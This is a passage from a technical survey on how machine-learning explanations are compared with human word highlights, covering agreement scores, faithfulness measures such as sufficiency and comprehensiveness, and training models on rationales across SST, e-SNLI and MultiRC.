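| Sentiment, English SST | 21 | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labor: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Forced labor: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
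| Forced labor: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labor: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the four forced-labor tasks use the same collection of articles. Overtime and violence have clear keywords, such as "hours" and "sexual", but an article can describe the abuse of vulnerable people without using any particular word. On the climate claims, the human annotators' average kappa with each other was only 0.36, so the best model's 0.24 is less poor than it looks.

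As with the smaller trained classifiers, higher accuracy did not always come with higher agreement. On the articles, Gemma was among the models with the highest agreement even though it classified poorly. The researchers requested highlights only after correct answers, so Gemma's agreement score excludes the articles it got wrong.

### Quoting evidence from MultiRC

In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 300 MultiRC items and quote the evidence from the passage. Each prompt included four worked examples. GPT-4 failed to return any valid quote for 2.0% of the items, and Gemini for 2.3%.

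| | Items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, correct answers | 253 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, wrong answers | 41 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, correct answers | 256 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrong answers | 37 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

These scores are high for MultiRC. Dividing recall by precision suggests that, on correct answers, GPT-4 quoted about 80% as much text as people highlighted. A random selection of that length would have an F1 of about 0.15. When members of the ERASER team marked MultiRC passages again, they reached an F1 of only 0.749. One advantage of quoting evidence is that the model can return whole sentences, like the human highlights, and the examples in the prompt show it what kind of quote to give.

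Gemini's precision and recall were both lower on wrong answers than on correct ones, as GPT-4's were. Its published F1 is the same for both, but the 0.67 for wrong answers cannot be an average over the same items as precision and recall. An item's F1 is never higher than the average of its precision and recall, so the mean F1 over those items could be at most 0.60. The published figure may leave out items where the quotes missed the highlight entirely.

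Elbakian and Carton also examined cases where the model missed much of the human highlight. They deleted the highlighted sentences and had the model judge the item again. GPT-4 was still right in 64% of these cases and Gemini in 69%. The researchers take this as a sign that the passages contained other usable evidence. But after the same deletion, both models were right on about 66% of all items, so the low-recall cases were not unusual. A model can also correctly reject a false answer just because it finds no support for it.

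Asking the models to quote evidence before answering did not improve their answers. GPT-4's accuracy was 86.1% when it quoted first and 89.7% when it answered first, and Gemini's accuracy changed by about one point.

### Conflicting results on faithfulness

Fayyaz and colleagues found attributions more faithful than lists, while Brandl and Eberle found that lists better identified the most influential words. Both groups masked highlighted words and observed the effect on the model, but their tests differ in many other ways.

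| | Fayyaz and colleagues | Brandl and Eberle |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B |
| Fine-tuning | Before and after | None |
| Texts | e-SNLI, fact-checking, medical biographies | SST, news articles |
| Wrong answers | Included | Excluded |
| Words masked | Up to the human word count, all at once | A growing share of the text |
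| Measure | Share of predictions that change | Fall in the correct answer's lead in probability |
| Attribution | Attention, gradient, Input×Gradient | Input×Gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation |

For this test, Fayyaz and colleagues requested highlights for the label that the model had predicted, not the correct one. Before fine-tuning, the test was almost useless on e-SNLI for Llama-2 and Mistral, because masking the entire input changed none of their predictions. After fine-tuning, masking the highlighted words changed these shares of predictions:

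| | Listed words | Gradient | Input×Gradient | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.3% | 45.0% | 46.0% | 28.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.3% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 27.0% |

For Llama-3 and Mistral, masking the words the model listed had less effect than masking random words. This may be partly because the lists were too short. The researchers capped the number of masked words, but a model could list fewer words than requested or words that were not in the text.

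Brandl and Eberle instead masked words gradually. Masking the words the model itself had listed caused the steepest early fall in the correct answer's lead, especially within the first 5–10% of the text. However, at each step they tested the listed words and masked whichever lowered the lead most, whereas for the attribution methods they followed each method's own ranking. When they masked the listed words in random order, the fall was less pronounced.

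This difference in treatment could explain much of the conflict. The experiment shows that the lists contained some very influential words, but the attribution methods might have done as well if the researchers had also searched for the best order of those methods' top words.

The choice of attribution method is a less likely explanation. In Brandl and Eberle's tests, Input×Gradient was consistently less faithful than layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it up at each layer. Fayyaz and colleagues did not use layer-wise relevance propagation, and attributions still did better in their study.

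The attributions' preference for formatting tokens in Brandl and Eberle's study matters more, because these tokens leave less room at the top of the ranking for words from the article. For the articles about abuse of vulnerability, formatting tokens made up 32% of the top-ranked tokens analyzed for Mistral, about 17% for Llama and Qwen, and 6% for Gemma. For the lists, the share was below 4%.

In the medical biographies, the choice of model and fine-tuning also seem to matter. Before fine-tuning, masking the words Llama-3 listed changed 36.9% of its predictions, compared with 28.8% for words chosen by Input×Gradient. This agrees in direction with the result of Brandl and Eberle, who also studied untuned models on tasks they handle well. The gap is only about nine biographies, though, and for Llama-2 and Mistral, masking the words chosen by gradients had more effect than masking the listed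 words, even on this task.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares the input words that influenced a model's answer with those that influenced its written explanation. It tests two Llama models on multiple-choice questions and excludes punctuation and formatting tokens. On one set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a version of Integrated Gradients. The correlation was about the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

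When Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations of the same answer, the LIME correlation averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best. They also trained the models to write explanations that relied on the same words as the answer. This raised the correlation for the attribution method used in training, but not for other types. Whether an explanation appears to reflect the answer can therefore depend on both the sample and the attribution method.

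These studies all test highlights from models well behind the best models of late 2026. GPT-4 Turbo dates from April 2024, and the open models in the two conflicting studies have at most 12 billion parameters. Štulc and Drchal used newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, but for tasks such as finding names and grammatical errors rather than explaining answers. Current models would probably not label most e-SNLI pairs as entailment, so repeating the comparison without fine-tuning could give a different result.

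### Predicting the model's next answer

Another way to compare explanations is to test whether they help someone predict what the model will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did this with 1,204 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. They gave the judge, GPT-5-mini, one question, the tested model's answer to it, and the other question, and had it predict the model's answer to the other question. They then added an explanation of the first answer and measured how many more predictions exactly matched the model's answers.

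The experiments used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models wrote some of the explanations themselves. The others came from an attribution method that changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. A template then turned the top-scoring word or sentence into a statement about what the model relied on.

| Explanation | Gain in exact matches, percentage points |
|---|---|
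| Top-scoring word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Top-scoring sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Model's justification, written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

The judge's prompt did not include the passage, so any explanation that quoted or paraphrased the passage gave the judge new facts. This probably accounts for part of the advantage of sentences and step-by-step reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama.

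The attribution scores were somewhat useful. For Llama, the top-scoring sentence improved predictions by 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence. But when Hong and Roth used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from the top-scoring sentence fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from reasoning was still 17.9.

The poor result for single words is weak evidence against word-level highlights in general, because the word was often just part of the answer. When a model answered "Arthur Woolf" to a question about who patented an engine, the explanation gave "Arthur" as the most important token, which gave the judge no new information. In natural-language inference, by contrast, highlighting "five" and "ten" can explain a contradiction without repeating the label.

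## Models trained to reproduce human highlights

Researchers can train a model on human highlights, just as they train it on labels, and then compare its selections with the human highlights on new texts. The agreement scores are usually much higher than those of saliency methods, but they show only that the model learned to predict what annotators mark. When a model has never learned from highlights, a match is at least a hint that it used the same words as the annotators.

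*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) is a framework for training a classifier together with a model that selects words. The researchers trained one selector on the human highlights and paired it with two kinds of classifier, one that read the whole text and one that read only the selected words.

| | Agreement with human highlights (AUPRC) | Classifier reads everything | Classifier reads only the selection |
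|---|---|---|---|
| SST, accuracy | 0.844 | 0.949 | 0.790 |
| e-SNLI, macro F1 | 0.879 | 0.908 | 0.734 |
| MultiRC, macro F1 | 0.718 | 0.699 | 0.384 |

The published agreement scores are identical for the two pairings of selector and classifier, presumably because both used the same trained selector. The scores measure only the selector's agreement with human highlights, so they can't be used to assess either classifier.

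### Where highlights enter the training

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed the extract-then-predict design in 2016, which trains on labels alone, without human highlights. A selector gives each word of the couch pair a probability of being selected, then samples a selection, perhaps "sits", "couch" and "laying". A separate classifier labels the pair from those words alone. Penalties discourage long or scattered selections. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through the yes-or-no choice of selecting a word, so the original design uses REINFORCE, which tries random selections and makes the ones that led to good results more likely.

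The simplest way to use human highlights is to add a loss that penalizes the selector for each word where its probability differs from the annotator's choice. A pipeline goes further by training the selector on highlights and the classifier separately on highlighted text.

The other options add a loss to an ordinary classifier that reads everything. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the total as

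$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

where the first term is the usual classification loss, the second measures how far the classifier's saliency scores are from the human highlight, and λ sets the balance. The scores can come from a method such as Integrated Gradients, which makes this a loss on attributions. A loss on attention compares the attention weights with the highlight instead.

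On SST, Chan and colleagues found that training Integrated Gradients scores to match human highlights barely changed their AUPRC, which was 0.476 with the highlights and 0.481 without. Random scores got 0.449, while a separate selector trained on highlights did much better, at 0.858. They explain that Integrated Gradients has no adjustable parameters of its own, so its scores can change only if the classifier does. They also approximated the integral with just three steps to save time, which may have made the scores too crude to train well.

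A separate selector needs few highlighted examples. When trained with highlights for 0.5% of the SST training sentences, or about 35, it still reached an AUPRC of around 0.75. This is unsurprising, because SST's highlights are mostly strong sentiment words.

### ERASER's results

DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model with and without a loss on the selector and compared both versions with a pipeline of two BERT models.

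| | Classification, macro F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e-SNLI** | | | |
| Lei et al., labels only | 0.903 | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| Lei et al., labels and highlights | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| BERT pipeline | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
| **MultiRC** | | | |
| Lei et al., labels only | 0.648 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Lei et al., labels and highlights | 0.655 | 0.271 | 0.456 |
| BERT pipeline | 0.633 | 0.416 | 0.412 |

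On e-SNLI, the model trained without human highlights had about the same token F1 as marking every word would. Training on highlights raised token F1 to 0.692, so the selector predicted them about as well as a second annotator, who would probably score around 0.67. The pipeline classified far less accurately, even though its highlights matched people's slightly better.

On MultiRC, the version trained without highlights had a token F1 of zero, which DeYoung and colleagues attribute to the REINFORCE training. The selector most likely learned to select nothing, since an empty selection incurs no length penalty. Yet classification F1 was 0.648, almost the same as the 0.655 of the version trained with highlights. If the selection was empty, the classifier must have relied on the question and candidate answer. The version trained with highlights made a much better selection but classified hardly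 any better, so there is little sign that its classifier made much use of the sentences it received.

IOU F1 and token F1 rank the two successful MultiRC models differently. The pipeline, which selects whole sentences as the annotators did, has the higher IOU F1. Lei and colleagues' design, which can select any words, has the higher token F1.

Training on human highlights did not help on every dataset. On ERASER's film reviews, it lowered token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285, although it raised IOU F1 from 0.012 to 0.124.

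### Setting the share of text in advance

Penalizing any departure from a target length can prevent an empty selection. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reports that training became much more stable with a penalty on the gap between the share of text selected across a batch and a target share. The improvement was greatest for the REINFORCE version.

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, build the target into a probability model. An information bottleneck keeps as little information about the input as possible while preserving what predicts the label. In their version, the selector gives sentence j a probability θ_j of being kept, and a prior π states how probable that should be before anyone has read the text. Training minimizes

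$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid \text{kept sentences})\big] + \beta \sum_j \left[\theta_j \ln\frac{\theta_j}{\pi} + (1-\theta_j)\ln\frac{1-\theta_j}{1-\pi}\right]$$

The first term is the classifier's loss on the correct label y. The second term, weighted by β, is the KL divergence, which measures how far each θ_j is from π.

For MultiRC the researchers set π to 0.25. In a passage of 15 sentences, the second term is zero if every sentence has a probability of 0.25. With β = 1, it is about 4.3 if the selector is certain to drop every sentence and 20.8 if it is certain to keep every one. The term therefore penalizes dropping everything, which a plain length penalty does not. A sentence's probability should move far from 0.25 only if that helps the classifier enough to outweigh the penalty.

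Paranjape and colleagues found REINFORCE unstable and replaced the yes-or-no choices with a smooth approximation during training. At test time, the selector keeps the top 25% of sentences. The table shows their results on MultiRC.

| | Classification, weighted F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 0.668 | 0.291 |
| Length penalty with a target | 0.617 | 0.217 |
| Information bottleneck, labels only | 0.621 | 0.249 |
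| BERT pipeline, trained on highlights | 0.633 | 0.412 |
| Same selector, highlights for 25% of training items | 0.664 | 0.540 |
| Human highlights as input | 0.766 | 1 |

When trained without human highlights, the information bottleneck scored higher than the length penalty but lower than marking the whole passage. The whole-passage score implies that people highlighted about 17% of the text, so marking a random quarter of it would give a token F1 of about 0.20. The method was therefore only slightly better than chance at finding the highlighted sentences. The researchers still used some highlights, to choose π by checking agreement on validation data.

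Training with human highlights for a quarter of the items more than doubled token F1 and brought classification performance almost level with that of a model that reads the whole passage. These runs replaced the bottleneck term with a loss on the highlights. The highlighted items may cover much more than a quarter of the questions, because all candidate answers to a question share a highlight. With five candidates per question, a random quarter of the items would include at least one from about three quarters of the questions.

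The IOU F1 scores in this study, such as 0.544 for the version with highlights, aren't comparable with ERASER's because Paranjape and colleagues lowered the threshold for a match from 0.5 to 0.1. They left out e-SNLI because its inputs have only one or two sentences and its highlights mark single words, whereas their main method selects sentences.

### Training attention on e-SNLI

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) wanted to make classifiers more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data. BERT classifies from the final representation of the marker at the start of its input. They trained the attention from this marker in the last layer, where each of the 12 attention heads computes its own weights.

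They gave each relevant word an equal share of the target attention. If the highlight for the couch pair is the only guide, "sits" and "laying" get 0.5 each and the other words get 0. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLI}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_{hi} - d_i)^2$$

where a_hi is the attention that head h gives to token i, d_i is the target, and H is the number of trained heads. Training three heads worked better than training all 12, perhaps because the others could keep their existing roles.

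The best targets combined the highlights with the words in e-SNLI's written explanations. When people had highlighted only hypothesis words, as on neutral pairs, the researchers used the written explanation alone, which could include premise words.

A control kept the extra loss but shuffled the targets within each sentence, which removed the information about which words mattered. The table shows accuracy in percent.

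| Test data | No attention loss | Human targets | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model got wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| MultiNLI, average of two sets | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.37 |
| HANS, where common shortcuts fail | 56.83 | 58.42 | – |
| ANLI, written to be difficult for models | 31.81 | 31.41 | – |

The gains are small, but the main comparison averages 25 training runs. Shuffled targets lowered accuracy, so the choice of words mattered. The larger gain on pairs that a hypothesis-only model got wrong suggests that the classifier made better use of the premise. This gain is stronger evidence of a change in behavior than any agreement score, because the researchers did not train the model specifically to classify those pairs correctly.

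Agreement with the human highlights rose much more than accuracy. Token F1 between the trained heads and the highlights rose from 0.50 to 0.69 in the hypothesis and from almost zero to 0.57 in the premise. The premise score is only slightly above the 0.54 that LIME reached in Thorne and colleagues' study without learning from highlights. This may be partly because the training targets for neutral pairs included premise words, which the human highlights never include for those pairs.

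Carton, Kanoria and Tan's own methods of learning from highlights also improved accuracy by only 0.4% on e-SNLI, but by 3% on MultiRC. MultiRC has more room for improvement. Paranjape and colleagues' classifier scored about 10 points higher on it when given only the human highlights than when given the whole passage.

### What readers made of the highlights

Training on highlights can make explanations more convincing to readers. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, found that human judges preferred explanations from attention trained on highlights to those from attention trained without them.

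Chan and colleagues tested whether highlights help people guess a model's answer. Five annotators saw 50 random SST test sentences, each with some words highlighted, and chose the sentiment the model had most likely predicted. The researchers cut every explanation to the length of the human highlight. Two of the methods compared, UNIREX and A2R+P, had separate selectors trained on human highlights. UNIREX's classifier received the whole sentence, while A2R+P's main classifier received only the selected words.

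| Highlighted words | AUPRC on the SST test set | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.0% |
| Human highlights | 1 | 81.2% |
| UNIREX selector | 0.858 | 83.6% |
| A2R+P selector | 0.856 | 41.2% |

The human highlights did not bring the accuracy of the guesses close to 100%. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign of the gap between reasons for the correct label and reasons for a model's prediction. But in the first two rows people had no model prediction to guess, because the researchers counted the dataset's label as the correct answer. Those rows show how well people recognized the sentiment of a sentence, which they did better without highlights. The highlights may have distracted them, or the question about a model may have led them to second-guess an obvious answer.

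A2R+P's selections matched the human highlights almost as well as UNIREX's did, yet people guessed its predictions correctly less often than chance. For the review "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", its classifier predicted positive, but the words it selected resembled the human highlights supporting a negative label. All five annotators gave this explanation the lowest possible rating for how well it fitted the prediction. A selector that has learned to pick words supporting the correct label will still pick them when the classifier is wrong.

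However, the size of the effect is doubtful. A2R+P classified 81% of the full SST test set correctly. If people recognized the true sentiment about 90% of the time, a guessing rate of 41% would mean that its classifier was right on only about 40% of the study's sentences. In a random sample of 50 sentences, accuracy would almost never fall that far below 81%.

### Do sufficient highlights help training?

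Training a model to attend to a highlight might help if the highlight contains enough information to predict the label. Kamp and colleagues tested this on SST, e-SNLI and four other datasets in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025). They measured sufficiency as the model's probability for the correct label on the full text minus its probability on the highlighted words alone, so a value near zero means the highlight is enough.

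Four small language models were fine-tuned with and without a loss on attention in the last layer, three times each. The table shows the ratio of classification F1 with the attention loss to F1 without it.

| | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| e-SNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On SST, even the 3% gain for ModernBERT could be due to chance. On e-SNLI, ModernBERT and GPT-Neo became slightly worse. The BERT result does not contradict Stacey and colleagues, whose gain on SNLI corresponds to a ratio of 1.004. Three runs are too few to detect such a small difference.

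Gains were larger on some other tasks. ModernBERT improved by 22% on one version of a hate-speech dataset, and BERT by 14% at recognizing arguments about topics absent from its training data. But sufficiency did not reliably predict the gains. Across the six datasets, its correlation with improvement for BERT was −0.49, in the expected direction but far from significant. The correlation was weak or absent for the other models.

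On individual texts, BERT and GPT-Neo were more often correct where the full text gave a much higher probability than the highlight alone. Kamp and colleagues had expected the reverse, with models doing best where the highlight was sufficient. They conclude that the measure reflects how the highlight and its context interact, not how informative the highlight is.

Some of this pattern follows from the definition. If the difference is above 0.5, the model must give the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, so its prediction is correct. If the difference is below −0.5, that probability must be below 0.5, so with two classes the prediction is wrong. The measure therefore depends partly on whether the model was right on the full text, which makes it a poor guide for choosing which highlights to train on.

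## Whether models rely on the words people highlight

If a model reaches its answers differently from a person, a correct explanation of it should disagree with human highlights. The clearest case is a classifier that reads only the hypothesis, like the imagined one that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "laying" there. The premise cannot affect its output, so Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give every premise word a score of zero. For the couch pair, the explanation is "laying", with a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a token F1 of 0.67. Adding "sits" would make the explanation false but raise its F1 to 1.

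A correct explanation of a classifier that ignores the premise could still score fairly well, so the score alone would not show that the premise was ignored. Typical sentence lengths and the highlighting shares from Thorne and colleagues' study suggest that about half of the highlighted words in e-SNLI's test pairs are in the hypothesis. An explanation that marked all of those words and no others would have a token F1 of about 0.67 over the whole dataset, higher than LIME scored on either sentence in that study.

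Most trained classifiers are less extreme. Stacey and colleagues' BERT classifier correctly labeled 79% of the SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model got wrong, so it must have used the premise on many of them. But a classifier can compare the sentences in one pair and take a shortcut in the next, and the human highlights don't show which it did for a given pair.

### When the classifier gets the answer wrong

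Human highlights justify the correct label, so it is unclear what agreement with them means when the classifier chooses a different label. Suppose a classifier labels the couch pair an entailment because "man" and "couch" occur in both sentences. A correct explanation of that answer marks those two words and has an F1 of 0, because people highlighted other words. Computing saliency for "contradiction" instead could raise the F1 to 1, but the explanation would then be for an answer the classifier did not give.

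Wrong answers can make up a large part of a test. ERASER's MultiRC classifier had a macro F1 of 0.655, so it probably got about a third of the items wrong. Leaving them out, as Brandl and Eberle did, removes the problem but scores each model on different texts. Reporting scores for right and wrong answers separately, as Elbakian and Carton did, keeps more information.

If an explanation is known to be faithful, its agreement with human highlights can be informative even when the model's answer is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) describes how a developer debugging a model might use highlights to find out whether it relied on the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. MultiRC suits this use because its highlights mark the relevant sentences whichever candidate answer the model is judging.

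### Agreement as a measure of plausibility

The usual reply to these objections is that agreement measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is the wrong goal. They note that people explain things for reasons such as teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame and justifying themselves. Justification aims to persuade, but a model's users don't need persuading. They need to understand the decision so they can judge whether it was reasonable. A persuasive explanation is harmful when the model is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg compare a wrong decision to an innocent mistake, and a wrong decision with a persuasive explanation to an intentional lie.

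They illustrate this with an invented review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The model has a classifier and a separate selector trained on human highlights. In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed". The selector therefore chooses a negative label because of "Iran", but sends "disappointed" to the classifier, since people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive. The explanation looks sensible and agrees with human highlights, but it doesn't show what caused the decision.

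This example also casts doubt on the common claim that two-part models are inherently faithful because the classifier receives only the selected words. DeYoung and colleagues make this claim and so report no faithfulness scores for these models. The claim is true of the classifier but doesn't account for why the selector chose those words. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether selections can carry hidden information by training a separate network to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On a two-class version of SST, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the network was right 59.7% and 62.8% of the time for two such models, and 52.2% for a third whose parts were trained separately. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the classifiers used the positions.

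The argument is strongest against training models to produce explanations that match human highlights. It is weaker against reporting agreement alongside a faithfulness score, because someone may reasonably want explanations that are both correct and easy to read.

Agreement with human highlights may not measure plausibility at all, because readers do not simply take in what a saliency map shows. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded to show its supposed importance to a sentiment model. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so the workers had no other valid information about a word's importance.

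Shading had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger colored area. They were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually as the study went on. People also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment, which suggests that they were partly rating how much the words mattered to them. One participant gave a strongly shaded full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter.

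| Study | Ratings | Effects besides shading |
|---|---|---|
| English reviews, random shading | 7,500 | Word length, sentence length, sentiment, order in the study, rank within the sentence |
| German fact-checking, random shading | 3,750 | Word length, sentence length, order in the study, word position, capitalization, grammatical role |
| English reviews, Integrated Gradients | 9,000 | Word length, word frequency, rank within the sentence |

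Only word length had a significant effect in all three studies, and bar charts removed it. The effect of sentiment appeared in only one of the two studies that tested it, so it is less certain. If it is real, readers tend to correct an explanation toward what they already believe. They would then find a saliency map that marks punctuation or a message header more reasonable than its agreement score suggests, and might miss the problem it reveals. Schuff and colleagues did not ask how convincing the maps were, so their study is only indirect evidence about plausibility. Still, a score that compares two sets of words cannot capture the effects of how those words look on the page.

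### Keeping or deleting the highlighted words

Tests of faithfulness change something, such as the model's weights, and observe the result. Atanasova and colleagues randomized the weights for their second baseline. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on verbal descriptions of a model's internal states, repeats an earlier finding that an explanation explains nothing about the model if it stays the same when the weights are randomized.

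The two most common tests change the input. Sufficiency measures how far the prediction survives when only the marked words remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those words are gone. Let x be the full text, E the marked words, and p the classifier's probability for the label it predicted on the full text. Carton and colleagues define

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(E)\big)$$

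$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(x \setminus E)\big)$$

Both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. DeYoung and colleagues define sufficiency as p(x) − p(E), so lower is better, and they allow negative values. Readers have to check which definition a paper uses, because a sufficiency of 0.05 is excellent under DeYoung and colleagues' definition but terrible under the other.

The formulas apply to any set of words, including human highlights. For the couch pair, "sits" and "laying" have a sufficiency of 0.002 and a comprehensiveness of 0.999. The classifier's probability for its answer must therefore have been at least 0.999 on the full pair, between 0.001 and 0.002 on the two highlighted words, and at most 0.001 on the other 22. The classifier could not reach its answer without the highlighted words or from them alone.

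An explanation can also do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, so the two metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier reliably detects either conflict between the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking". One explanation marks "women" and "men". Those words are enough for the classifier to predict contradiction, but deleting them leaves "running" and "walking", so the prediction stays the same and comprehensiveness is 0. Another explanation marks "women" and "running". Those words do not conflict, so they are insufficient, but deleting them removes both conflicts, so comprehensiveness is high.

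Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible for these two measures and for a third that tests whether the scores predict changes in output. They conclude that the choice of measure is not neutral, and argue that faithfulness is only partly specified until someone states what the explanation is meant to show about the model. The words an explanation picks out may have been enough for the model's output without being necessary for it, or the reverse.

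### Correcting for the output on empty input

A classifier gives some probability to each label even when the input is empty. Carton and colleagues found an extreme case among comments labeled for personal attacks. Annotators had highlighted nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", and this empty highlight had a sufficiency of 0.971 because the classifier predicted "no attack" by default.

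They therefore compare each score with what the empty input gives. The null difference is

$$D = \max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(\varnothing)\big)$$

and their normalized scores, which they also limit to the range from 0 to 1, are equivalent to

$$\text{normalized sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{sufficiency}}{D}$$

$$\text{normalized comprehensiveness} = \frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{D}$$

Suppose a classifier's probability for its answer is 0.90 on the full text, 0.70 on the marked words alone, 0.65 on the remaining words and 0.60 on an empty input. Sufficiency is 0.80, which looks good, and comprehensiveness is 0.25, which looks poor. The null difference is 0.30, so normalized sufficiency is 0.33 and normalized comprehensiveness is 0.83. The marked words restore only a third of the confidence that the full text adds, but deleting them removes most of it.

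Normalization makes almost no difference for the couch pair. D cannot exceed 1, so normalized sufficiency is at most 0.002 and normalized comprehensiveness is at least 0.999. Normalization matters more for neutral pairs, because Carton and colleagues' strongest classifier was biased toward "neutral". Without normalization, even a useless highlight on a neutral pair can seem sufficient.

Normalization has a weakness when D is small. On SST, a logistic regression model often gave its answer a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7, so D was small and the normalized scores were very high. If the classifier is as confident on empty input as on the full text, D is zero and the scores are undefined.

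### Human highlights tested on four classifiers

Carton and colleagues used these measures to test human highlights on six datasets. They trained logistic regression, random forest, LSTM and RoBERTa classifiers. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, was the most accurate on every dataset. But on five of the six, human highlights had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests.

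The simple models' advantage in sufficiency does not mean that they relied more on the words people highlight. A weak classifier's output may hardly change no matter which words are deleted, so almost any selection looks sufficient but not comprehensive. Human highlights had very low comprehensiveness for the simple models, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa. After normalization, the weaker models no longer had a general advantage in sufficiency.

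The scores also depend on when training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy was stable after one pass through the training data, but both measures kept fluctuating. Kamp and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that results depend on the model. Given only the same highlighted words, BERT tended to become less confident in the correct label and ModernBERT more confident.

For RoBERTa, human highlights had a sufficiency of 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC, with SST almost the same as MultiRC. Carton and colleagues found that when RoBERTa saw only the highlights, its accuracy fell on e-SNLI and SST but rose on MultiRC, even though SST and MultiRC had similar sufficiency scores.

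One reason may be that sufficiency can be low even when the highlights correct a classifier's mistake. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives "True" a probability of 0.8 on a full MultiRC passage, but only 0.2 on the highlighted sentences alone. The answer is now right, but sufficiency is only 0.4 because it is based on the probability of the label the classifier first chose. MultiRC passages contain many irrelevant sentences that can mislead a classifier, so removing them can correct mistakes. SST sentences have little irrelevant text to remove, and the highlights sometimes include praise from negative reviews.

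The classifiers in this test were trained on full texts but evaluated on fragments. Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the highlights alone, which improved its accuracy on highlights in four of the six datasets. The improvement was large on e-SNLI, though some of it may come from the highlighting rules, which reveal neutral labels.

### Deleting highlighted words at random

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness do not show how the words in a highlight work together. To study this, Carton and colleagues moved a random share of the words from each human highlight to the rest of the text. They raised that share from 0% to 100% in steps of 5% and plotted how the two normalized scores fell.

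The review "A warm, funny, engaging film" has three words that each reveal the sentiment. Removing one from the highlight leaves two, so sufficiency falls slowly. But the removed word is now in the rest of the text, where it is enough to reveal the sentiment, so comprehensiveness falls fast. If a classifier needs both "sits" and "laying" in the couch pair, sufficiency should instead fall as soon as either word is missing from the highlight, while comprehensiveness should stay high until both are in the rest of the text.

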